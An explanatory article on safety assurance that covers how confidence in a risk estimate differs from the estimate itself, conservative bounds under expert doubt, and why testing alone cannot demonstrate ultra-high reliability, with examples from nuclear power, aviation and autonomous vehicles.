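# Safety assurance: how confident we can be that a system's risk is acceptably low

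## What does assurance add to a risk estimate?

Safety assurance means working out how confident people can be that a system's risk is acceptably low, and showing the grounds for that confidence to whoever has to decide about the system. "Assurance" can also mean the justified confidence that results. Engineers and regulators practise assurance in nuclear power, aviation, road vehicles and other industries where a failure can kill people, and developers of advanced AI have begun to borrow their methods. Much of this work uses safety cases and safety management systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety management system is the set of arrangements an organisation keeps in place to find, control and monitor safety risks.

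Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) multiplies the two, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can carry the same risk. A risk estimate is a value or bound for that quantity, based on analysis, testing or judgement. Assurance concerns how much reason there is to believe the estimate. Suppose two engineers each estimate one failure in a thousand demands, one after ten thousand tests and the other after an afternoon of spreadsheet calculations. A licensing authority has far better reason to believe the engineer who ran the tests.

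### A reactor that has to shut down

A nuclear reactor needs a way to stop the chain reaction when something goes wrong. Sensors measure temperature and pressure, a logic unit compares the readings with set limits, and the control rods drop into the core when a reading crosses its limit. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines such a safety system as everything needed to detect the fault, decide and act, including any supporting service whose failure could impair the rest, such as maintenance, testing and calibration. A risk estimate for the shutdown function therefore has to allow for a badly calibrated sensor as well as a stuck rod.

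This function rarely has to act, so a failure rate per hour is an awkward way to describe it. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails dangerously on a given occasion when it is needed. Rushby reports that in early nuclear protection, testing typically had to support a figure below 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. To turn that into a risk, we can use invented numbers. If a demand arises once a year, a function with a failure probability of 10⁻³ will fail to stop the reactor about once in a thousand years. If the resulting accident would cost 5 billion dollars, the risk is 5 million dollars a year.

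That figure is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty about what will happen. Even an engineer who knew that the probability was exactly 10⁻³ could not say whether the system would fail on next year's demand. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about whether the analysis is right. The probability might really be 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻² if the analysis missed something. More testing reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty, which changes only if somebody alters the reactor or the way its operators run it. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on assessing systems with more than one channel, an assessor can probably never know the aleatory probability of dangerous failure and has to work with an epistemic one that reflects the available evidence.

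The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, shows where the epistemic part can lie. It has a computer-based primary system and a secondary system that does not rely on computers. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, reported separate assessments of the two and found that both met their reliability requirements. They also reported that the reliability the assessors could claim was limited by the rate assigned to common-mode failures, not by the rate of random failures. In a common-mode failure, a single event or cause disables two or more components at once. Engineers can estimate random failures of a relay from records of many similar relays. They have far fewer records of one design error disabling every channel at once, so an assigned rate depends much more on judgement, and at Sizewell it was probably among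 the hardest inputs to check.

A favourable risk estimate was not enough for the regulator. A minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

Analysts traditionally deal with doubt by adjusting the estimate. ONR describes a best estimate as one without deliberate bias, but adds that some conservatism may be necessary where uncertainty is high, to avoid "unjustifiable optimism". This is sensible, but a reader who sees 10⁻³ cannot tell whether the analyst has good evidence for that figure or suspects 10⁻⁴ and has added a margin out of caution. Stating the estimate and the confidence in it separately avoids this problem.

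### Confidence in the measurement

George Jelen and Jeffrey Williams defined assurance as confidence in the accuracy of a risk measurement in *A Practical Approach to Measuring Assurance*, a paper for the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in December 1998. They were writing about computer security, where the harm is usually financial loss, but the definition doesn't depend on the type of harm. They argued that a system's owner needs to ask how secure the system is and how confident they are in that answer. A risk measurement covers only the first question.

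*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the same distinction using weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow. Such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, so she can say she is 95% confident. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind the forecast, not the weather. It would still be a separate figure if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

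Assurance and risk can therefore vary independently. Suppose engineers put the shutdown function through 1,000 realistic test demands and it fails 100 of them. The estimated probability of failure on demand is then 0.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.12. The risk is about a hundred times the 10⁻³ the plant needs, but assurance is high because the test leaves little doubt about the estimate. If a desk analysis gives 10⁻⁵ for a rival design that exists only on paper, the estimated risk is tiny but there is almost no assurance.

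Test failures can therefore raise assurance. Before the tests, the engineers might have placed the failure probability anywhere from 10⁻⁴ to one half. After a hundred failures, they know it to within two percentage points. But if the function had passed 5,000 tests and then failed once through a mechanism that nobody had modelled, the estimate would go up and confidence in it might well go down, because the failure would show that their model was incomplete.

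The independence is easy to miss because the same people often do both jobs. An engineer who finds a flaw during testing usually fixes it, so risk tends to fall as assurance work proceeds, but the fix is what lowers the chance of failure. *Building Confidence* (Haugen, 2025), a paper from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes assurance as an epistemic activity, whereas risk management also intervenes in the world. It distinguishes "system risk", the chance of undesired consequences from operating the system, from "assurance risk", the chance of a wrong decision because the knowledge behind it was weak or inaccurate. Assurance risk includes rejecting a sound system as well as accepting a bad one.

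Jelen and Williams also gave their definition a mathematical form. Write R for the true risk and R* for the estimate. Let d be a margin of error and e the doubt that remains, so that confidence is 1 − e. Then

$$P(R^* - d < R < R^* + d) = 1 - e$$

The probability that the true risk lies within a margin d of the estimate R* is 1 − e, where e is the doubt. In their example, an analyst is 95% confident that a loss is between 4 and 7 million dollars. The estimate is then 5.5 million, the margin is 1.5 million, and the doubt is 0.05, which is the probability that the true loss is below 4 million or above 7 million.

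On this measure, assurance is a pair of numbers, a margin and a confidence level, and neither is useful without the other. For example, we can be 100% confident that a probability of failure lies between 0 and 1, but only because every probability does. With the same evidence, a narrower margin means lower confidence, because a narrow range inside a wide one cannot contain more probability than the wide one. Suppose the analyst's belief about the loss follows a bell curve around 5.5 million, with 95% confidence that the loss is between 4 and 7 million. Halving the margin, to give a range of 4.75 to 6.25 million, cuts the confidence to about 67%. Raising the confidence to 99% widens the range to about 3.5 to 7.5 million. Narrowing the range without losing confidence requires more evidence.

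Barrett and colleagues describe the same trade-off for claims stated in words. A developer who claims that an AI system poses no cyber risk will find it hard to justify much confidence in that claim. The same evidence may support more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage.

The symmetrical interval needs two adjustments for safety. First, the upper limit matters most, because a regulator seldom worries that a reactor might be safer than estimated. In the bell-curve version of the example, the confidence that the loss is below 7 million is 97.5%, since half of the 5% doubt covers losses below the interval. Second, adding and subtracting a margin makes little sense for very small probabilities, because a range like 10⁻³ plus or minus 2 × 10⁻³ would reach below zero. Engineers tend to think in factors instead,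 such as "within a factor of three either way".

Few assessors have the data to draw a curve. They can get an interval more easily by running the analysis twice, once with every uncertain input at its most favourable plausible value and once with every one at its least favourable. If demands on the shutdown function arise between once in two years and twice a year, and its probability of failure on demand is between 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³, the best case is one failure to shut down in about 6,700 years and the worst case is one in about 170 years.

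The arithmetic behind that interval doesn't give a value for e, so the assessor still has to judge how likely the true risk is to fall between the two results. If the inputs vary independently, the interval is wider than necessary, because they will rarely all take their worst values together. An interval that is too narrow is more dangerous. Both runs use the same model, so if it omits a failure, such as a design error common to every channel, the true risk can be above the worst case, even when the interval is wide enough to seem cautious.

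### Rival definitions

Most people who work on assurance define it differently. The glossary kept by NIST, the US standards institute, lists several official definitions, and none ties assurance to the accuracy of a risk measurement. The most general comes from the 2019 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim is true or will become true. The claim can be about safety, security or any other property. A second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), has since replaced the first and added or changed some definitions. It is a vocabulary, and its scope excludes exactly how to measure, demonstrate or analyse a particular property. Jelen and Williams tried to provide such a measure.

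An older family of definitions treats assurance as confidence that the system meets its owners' needs. One entry in the NIST glossary defines it as the grounds for confidence that an entity meets its security objectives. A 2010 NATO guide, quoted in SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, defines it as justified confidence that the system functions as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Under these definitions, a system that plainly fails to meet its owners' needs cannot have any assurance.

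Other writers use "assurance" for the work that produces confidence. Rushby defines it as the task of finding and providing trustworthy means for justified belief in four claims: that the requirements match what the customer wants, that the assumptions describe the world correctly, that the specification satisfies the requirements, and that the finished system satisfies the specification. He needs all four. The reactor's software could perfectly implement "drop the rods above 350 degrees" and still give no protection if the right limit was 320, or if the sensor reads low in steam. The NATO guide uses "system assurance" for the confidence and "system assurance activities" for the work that produces it. The oil and gas industry's definition, recorded in the IADC Lexicon's *Assurance*, falls somewhere between the two, since it makes assurance the cumulative outcome of processes such as audits,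 assessments and reviews.

These definitions are practically equivalent for a safe, well-studied system, but they give different results for the shutdown function that failed 100 of its 1,000 tests.

| What assurance means | Assurance of the function that failed 100 of 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Confidence that the risk measurement is accurate (Jelen and Williams) | High: the failure probability is close to 0.1 |
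| Grounds for justified confidence in a claim (NIST, from the 2019 standard) | None for "below 10⁻³"; strong for "between 0.08 and 0.12" |
| Justified confidence that the system works as intended (the NATO guide in SEBoK) | Almost none |
| The task of justifying belief (Rushby) | Plenty of work done, which failed to justify belief in the system |

The claim-based definition is the most useful of these because it can express two of the others. It becomes Jelen and Williams's measure when the claim is "the true risk lies within d of the estimate", and the NATO sense when the claim is "the system meets its needs". Its drawback is that anyone who speaks of "high assurance" must name the claim.

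In the needs-met sense, low assurance can mean two different things. A function that failed its tests has low assurance, and so does a design that nobody has tested. A manager who hears only "low assurance" cannot tell whether to repair the system or study it. Jelen and Williams's pair of answers separates the two cases, and a manager needs both answers to decide whether to buy evidence or safeguards.

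Their definition has weaknesses. "Highly assured" sounds like praise, but it can describe a very dangerous system, so readers may misunderstand it. More seriously, the formula assumes that there is a true risk R for the estimate to be near. That is reasonable for a shutdown function that engineers can test thousands of times under known conditions. But in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), the safety researcher Ibrahim Habli denies that risk in general is an objective truth that can be calculated. He calls it a social construct, influenced by uncertainties that are hard to quantify, such as how people will actually use a tool. His point limits where the formula applies but doesn't refute it. Where nobody can say what would count as the true value, a figure such as "95% confident to within d" has no clear meaning, and it is better for the assessor to state a narrower claim that evidence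 could settle.

### What "acceptably low" requires

Before licensing a reactor, a regulator wants to believe that its risk is acceptably low, meaning below some threshold T. Besides an accurate risk estimate, the regulator therefore needs the threshold and a degree of belief that the true risk lies below it. Habli's definition of safety has the same parts. Safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk of harm, and since that freedom is rarely if ever certain, people communicate it with a degree of confidence.

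In the example of a 4 to 7 million dollar loss, the confidence that the risk is acceptable depends heavily on the limit T. With the same bell curve around 5.5 million, that confidence is above 99.9% if the owner can accept losses up to 8 million, about 74% if the limit is 6 million, and about 0.05% if it is 3 million. The measurement is equally accurate in all three cases, so the assurance, as Jelen and Williams define it, is the same. With the 6 million limit, the estimate of 5.5 million alone looks like a pass and hides the roughly 26% chance that the risk is unacceptable.

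Someone has to choose the threshold for acceptable risk, because studying the system cannot supply it. Rushby describes regulators, insurers and other interested parties setting it based on both the objective threat and public perception, which can differ widely. He puts typical yearly deaths in the United States at over 400,000 from medical errors, 35,000 on the roads and none from airplane crashes. Yet the guidance for commercial aircraft mentions a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. People dread harm more when it strikes many at once, when they did not choose the exposure and when they cannot control events. Habli goes further and treats acceptability as entirely a social matter, in which the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should have a say. Someone also has to choose how much doubt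 to tolerate, which the formula does not specify either.

Sources disagree about whether assurance and risk are as independent as Jelen and Williams's definition makes them. Haugen uses the definition of risk from an international standard on risk management, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This makes epistemic uncertainty part of the risk, and he concludes that stronger knowledge reduces risk even when the system is unchanged. That cannot be true in general, because knowledge sometimes reveals that a system is worse than anyone thought, as the hundred failed tests did. But he has a point about decisions. Reading a test report does not change the physical chance that the rods will stick, but the official who has to license the reactor does not know that chance and has to act on a probability that includes the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

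## How does doubt about an estimate change the risk?

The official licensing the reactor can average all the plausible values of the shutdown function's probability of failure on demand, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. The average is her probability that the function will fail the next time it is needed.

Suppose she gives a 50% chance to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, a 40% chance to 10⁻³ and a 10% chance to 10⁻². For her, the chance of failure on the next demand is

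$$0.5\times 10^{-4} + 0.4\times 10^{-3} + 0.1\times 10^{-2} = 0.00145$$

A decision about the next demand needs a single probability of failure that combines the estimate with the doubt about it. In one example, an assessor is 90% confident that a function fails no more than once in a thousand demands. The probability she has to act on is still higher than one in a thousand, and nearly 70% of it comes from the failure rate she thinks least likely.

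In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) called this structure "probability of frequency". They used "frequency" for how often something would happen over many trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. They defined the scale of belief with a lottery. Giving something a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. If someone is unsure how often a coin lands heads, their beliefs about that frequency form a curve, and their probability of heads on the next toss is the curve's mean. In these terms, the reactor's probability of failure on demand is a frequency, and the official's 50%, 40% and 10% are probabilities.

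Risk depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching in for his letters, while anyone who knew about the snake would have seen a great deal. But they thought two rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same risk curve, so risk is not a matter of taste.

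They also warned that reducing the curve to one number loses a lot of information. Suppose long testing has established that a second shutdown function fails with a probability of almost exactly 0.00145. The two functions are equally likely to fail on the next demand, but further tests are far more useful for the first, whose true failure probability may turn out to be 10⁻⁴. The average is enough to decide whether to rely on a function once, but deciding whether to gather more evidence requires the whole curve. Regulators often settle for the average. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) quotes nuclear guidance to compare the mean with the acceptance criterion in most regulatory applications.

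### The most likely value and the mean

An engineer asked for a single failure probability may well give the value that seems most likely. This can be much lower than the mean, because beliefs about small probabilities are usually lopsided. If the most likely value is 0.003, the true value can be at most 0.003 lower but could be much higher.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the size of the effect for a log-normal belief, which is a bell curve over the logarithm of the failure probability. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

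$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{most likely value}} = e^{1.5\,\sigma^2}$$

With no spread, the mean equals the most likely value. When the spread, σ, is 1.2, the mean is roughly ten times the most likely value, and when σ is 1.7, it is nearly a hundred times. In the main example, the most likely value is 0.003, in the middle of the band from 0.001 to 0.01, which is one of the integrity levels that standards use to grade safety functions. The most likely value is 0.003 in every row below, and only the spread changes.

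| Spread (σ) | Confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 99% | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 67% | 0.01 |
| 1.20 | 42% | 0.026 |

Once confidence that the value is below 0.01 falls under about 67%, the mean rises above the band. For example, if an assessor thinks 0.003 is the most likely value and is 60% sure that the value is below 0.01, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.013 on this curve. That is above the band, even though the assessor's most likely value is inside it.

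The 67% figure depends on the log-normal shape and on where in the band the most likely value lies. The direction of the effect is more robust, since it requires only a curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the curve were symmetrical, more doubt would widen it without moving the mean. Bloomfield and colleagues found that using a gamma distribution, which also has a longer tail on the high side, changed their results little.

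Twelve experts from several European countries judged a safety function from a nuclear case study, in a test of whether real beliefs are lopsided. All knew safety-rated systems, and some had many years' experience of assessing them. They gave their judgements in four phases: after a 20-minute presentation, after receiving further information they had individually requested, after seeing the information given to everyone else, and after discussing one another's decisions. Three expressed doubt about the system by giving it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, yet their mean failure probability was 0.01, on the edge of the band.

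Ten per cent of doubt can easily raise the overall mean to 0.01. If a person puts 90% probability on values that average 0.003, the values in the other 10% need to average only 0.073 for this to happen.

The experiment cannot settle whether the majority or the three doubters judged better, because it had only twelve people judging one system and no true failure probability to compare their judgments with. Bloomfield and colleagues used it only to show that lopsided beliefs are plausible, and it does support that. Leaving out the doubters also makes the system look better. If each of the three had given a failure probability of 0.1, for instance, weighting all 12 experts equally would have put the mean at about 0.03.

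### The least favourable belief

Few experts can give a full probability distribution for a system's failure probability. They are more likely to commit to one point on it, such as 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. An assessor then has to decide how to account for the remaining 1% of doubt.

The licensing of Sizewell B raised this problem. The original requirement for the software-based primary protection system was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁴, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the plant's wider safety case found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the revised figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop,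 Bloomfield and colleagues write that the reasoning at one stage was roughly that being reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ justified treating a claim of only 10⁻³ as true. Nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either number, or how confident they needed to be.

Bloomfield and colleagues had already found the condition under which such reasoning works. Let y be the claimed bound on the failure probability and x the doubt, so that the expert's confidence in the claim is 1 − x. The expert has not said how belief is spread below y or above it. To get the least favourable belief that fits the statement, push the failure probability as high as it will go in each range. If the claim is true, the failure probability is y itself. If the claim is false, the failure probability is 1, so the system is certain to fail. The average is then

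$$(1-x)\,y + x\cdot 1 = x + y - xy$$

No belief that agrees with the expert's statement can give a chance of failure on the next demand higher than this figure, so an assessor can use it as a cautious estimate.

When x and y are both small, xy is negligible and the bound is approximately the doubt plus the claim. This sum must not exceed the requirement. Suppose the requirement is 1 in 1,000 and the expert claims 1 in 10,000. Subtracting the claim from the requirement leaves 9 in 10,000 for doubt, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence in the claim.

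Claiming a lower failure probability barely reduces the confidence needed. To meet a requirement of 10⁻³, even an expert who claimed that the system would never fail would need 99.9% confidence. *Toward a Formalism* opens with an example of the informal reasoning it sets out to support, in which somebody who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ feels entitled to treat 10⁻³ as certain. That belief gives an upper bound of 0.01001, about ten times the required 10⁻³. A requirement of 10⁻⁵ needs confidence above 99.999%, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubted that real experts would ever express such confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did.

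### Two branches

Certain failure is a harsh thing to assume about a system that skilled people have designed and checked. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, allow for a milder fallback. Let q_L be the claimed bound and p_L the confidence that it holds. Let q_H be a higher value that the assessor is sure the failure probability does not exceed, even if the claim is wrong. The chance of an accident on the next demand is then at most

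$$p_L\,q_L + (1-p_L)\,q_H$$

With q_H equal to 1, this is the worst-case bound again. In their example, the claim is 10⁻⁹ per flight, the confidence is 99% and the fallback is 10⁻³:

$$0.99\times 10^{-9} + 0.01\times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

The result is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and practically all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. Engineers who spent years improving the claim from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² without becoming more confident in it would still have a bound of 10⁻⁵. Only more confidence or a lower fallback makes a difference, as the same formula shows for other values:

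| Confidence in the claim of 10⁻⁹ | Fallback of 1 | Fallback of 10⁻³ | Fallback of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the argument with an airline passenger. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have one of 10⁻². A passenger who boards a new model knowing nothing more about it accepts a risk of up to about 10⁻³. The percentages are invented, but the example makes it hard to object to averaging over the models, because the safety of nine models in ten would be no reason for the passenger to ignore the danger of the tenth.

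*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same split to the claim that software contains no faults. Fault-free software cannot fail through a software fault, so the risk is the probability that faults are present multiplied by the chance of failure if they are. An expert may find it easier to defend a belief that software is fault-free than a belief that its failure rate is minute. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a very simple design with some formal verification gives a reason to think the engineers got it completely right. It is harder to explain why a system too complex to be free of faults should fail only once in a billion demands.

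### Flaws in the argument

Philosophers reached the same equation while studying catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let r be the report's figure, a the probability that its argument is sound, and f the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of catastrophe is

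$$a\,r + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and that if this argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Retractions of scientific papers can serve as a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed. A study of biomedical journals found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. However, the rate may be different in physics, and a team that knows lives are at stake may check its work more carefully than the average author.

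An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory left out radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within and was then unknown. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Varying the inputs to an analysis, as in the best-case and worst-case runs for the shutdown function, would not have exposed any of these mistakes.

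Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the risk from a hypothetical substance called strange matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times that bound.

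The argument did have a flaw, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays. Even if such collisions destroyed planets, any surviving observers would find that their own planet had been spared. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original bound.

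An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, which matters when moving numbers between the two formulas. The formula by Ord and colleagues uses the chance that the argument has a flaw. The engineers' formula uses the chance that the claimed bound is false, which may be much smaller. An assessor who combined a 1% rate of flawed arguments with the risk assumed for systems that exceed their claimed bound would overstate the risk.

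Doubt about the argument behind an estimate matters most when the estimate is tiny. If a report puts a risk at 10%, adding one in 100,000 for a possible flaw in the argument barely changes it. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the resulting risk is 10⁻¹², which is so much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ that the original estimate hardly affects the total.

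### Is the fallback arbitrary?

This arithmetic depends on a number that the assessor has little basis for choosing. Bishop and colleagues get 10⁻⁵ because they assume a fallback of 10⁻³, and a fallback of 10⁻¹ would have given 10⁻³. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They said that we have very little idea what that chance is, and concluded that anyone relying on so low a value should justify it.

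Engineers mainly reply that assessors can often find evidence for a fallback. Strigini observes that safety analyses tend to contain unused material that would support a backup claim, for example that the accident probability is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ is wrong. Regulators like to see this material, though it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, and the formula shows why they are right to. In his airliner example, if the backup claim of 10⁻⁴ still holds nine times out of ten when the main claim fails, the passenger's bound falls from about 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁴. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, report that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bound during early operation.

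Much less confidence is also needed if we can defend a limit on how wrong the claim could be. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that one could assume a claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100. For a claim of 10⁻⁴, this caps the failure probability at 10⁻², and the confidence needed to meet a requirement of 10⁻³ drops from 99.91% to about 91%. They add that such an assumption is harder to defend. A common design error or a wrong specification can raise the failure probability by more than a factor of 100, and a few complex systems have failed the first time they were put to real use.

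The other reply is to collect data. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often accepted safety claims have proved wrong, and by how much. In June 2025 Strigini was planning a report on airworthiness directives, which regulators issue when they find a dangerous flaw in an aircraft type already in service. Such records could replace some of the guesswork about p_L and q_H. They would not cover flaws that nobody has found, and they may be a poor guide to a new kind of system. For now, the formula is best used to show which assumptions a low figure depends on. An assessor who presents 10⁻⁹ as the risk has assumed either an extremely small doubt or a very low fallback, and should state which assumption they made.

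### Is the bound too pessimistic?

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the worst-case bound is "too conservative to have practical usefulness" when it rests only on what the expert believed beforehand. Failure-free operation improves the bound, because a system that has worked many times cannot be one that always fails.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a risk estimate close to zero should push the figure up. The true risk could be lower than estimated, but only slightly. Almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error raises the average. For an estimate close to 100%, the same reasoning lowers it.

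They also considered that their own method might be mistaken. Even with a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that the method is right would raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷. One objection is that the method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out a disastrous result. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. That reply is weaker for a reactor or a collider, where people can describe how the harm would happen.

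The objection has more force when the decision covers a system's whole life. The average gives the exact chance of failure on the next demand, but Strigini and Wright proved that using it as the true value for every later demand overstates the chance of at least one failure. They compare two systems over 1,000 demands. One has a failure probability known to be almost exactly 10⁻⁴ per demand, so it has about a 90% chance of surviving them all. The other has a mean failure probability of 10⁻², a hundred times higher, because it has a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of failing every time. Its chance of surviving them all is therefore 99%. A regulator who ranked the two by their means would choose the one that is almost ten times more likely to fail over those demands.

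The same thing happens to the expert with 99.91% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁴. The bound on the probability of failure at the next demand is 10⁻³. Treating that bound as the true value for 1,000 demands gives only a 37% chance of surviving them all, while the least favourable belief that fits the expert's statement gives 90%. Assessors therefore have to work out the worst case for the period they care about. A paper co-written by Rabiu Tsoho Muhammad (2025) derives such worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation for software.

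Estimates that are conservative for each component can also become optimistic when engineers combine them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that, in their experience, conservatism at one stage of an analysis does not necessarily carry through to others. Suppose the claims for two shutdown channels rest on the same assumption about the sensors. If the assumption holds, which is 99% likely, each channel has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If it doesn't, each has a failure probability of 0.1. Each channel's average failure probability is then about 0.0011, and an engineer who multiplies the two averages gets roughly a 1 in 800,000 chance that both channels fail on the next demand. But the assumption holds or fails for both channels together, so even if they otherwise fail independently, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, some eighty times higher.

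## How much confidence can testing and operating experience give?

Operation without failure reduces the uncertainty in a risk estimate. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how long the system has run compared with the average time between failures of the kind engineers want to rule out.

### Three divided by the bound

Suppose a function fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that it passes n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, engineers need a test so long that a function as bad as p would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

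$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. Supporting a claim of 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and Bishop and colleagues put the requirement for the same claim at 4,602 demands. Testing on this scale is practical. After Sizewell B was licensed, engineers ran a long series of realistic tests on the software of its primary protection system, and the results supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

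Allowing for failures makes the test longer. To give 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³, a plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 demands, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,300.

The same rule works for hours or miles. Showing that a catastrophic failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft. The American research organisation RAND did this calculation for road deaths in 2016. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover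 that distance.

RAND's press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), warned that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Developers at the time had driven far fewer. A fleet that caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without killing anyone.

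### The 1993 papers

Two papers published in 1993 showed that testing alone could not support the reliability that aircraft software was supposed to have. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

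$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a program has run for some time without failing, the observer can therefore give only even odds that it will run for another period of the same length without failing, and one chance in eleven that it will run for a further period ten times as long. For the observer to give even odds that the program will survive the next billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

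In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long engineers would have to test it in a laboratory, on average, to see a single failure. Testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

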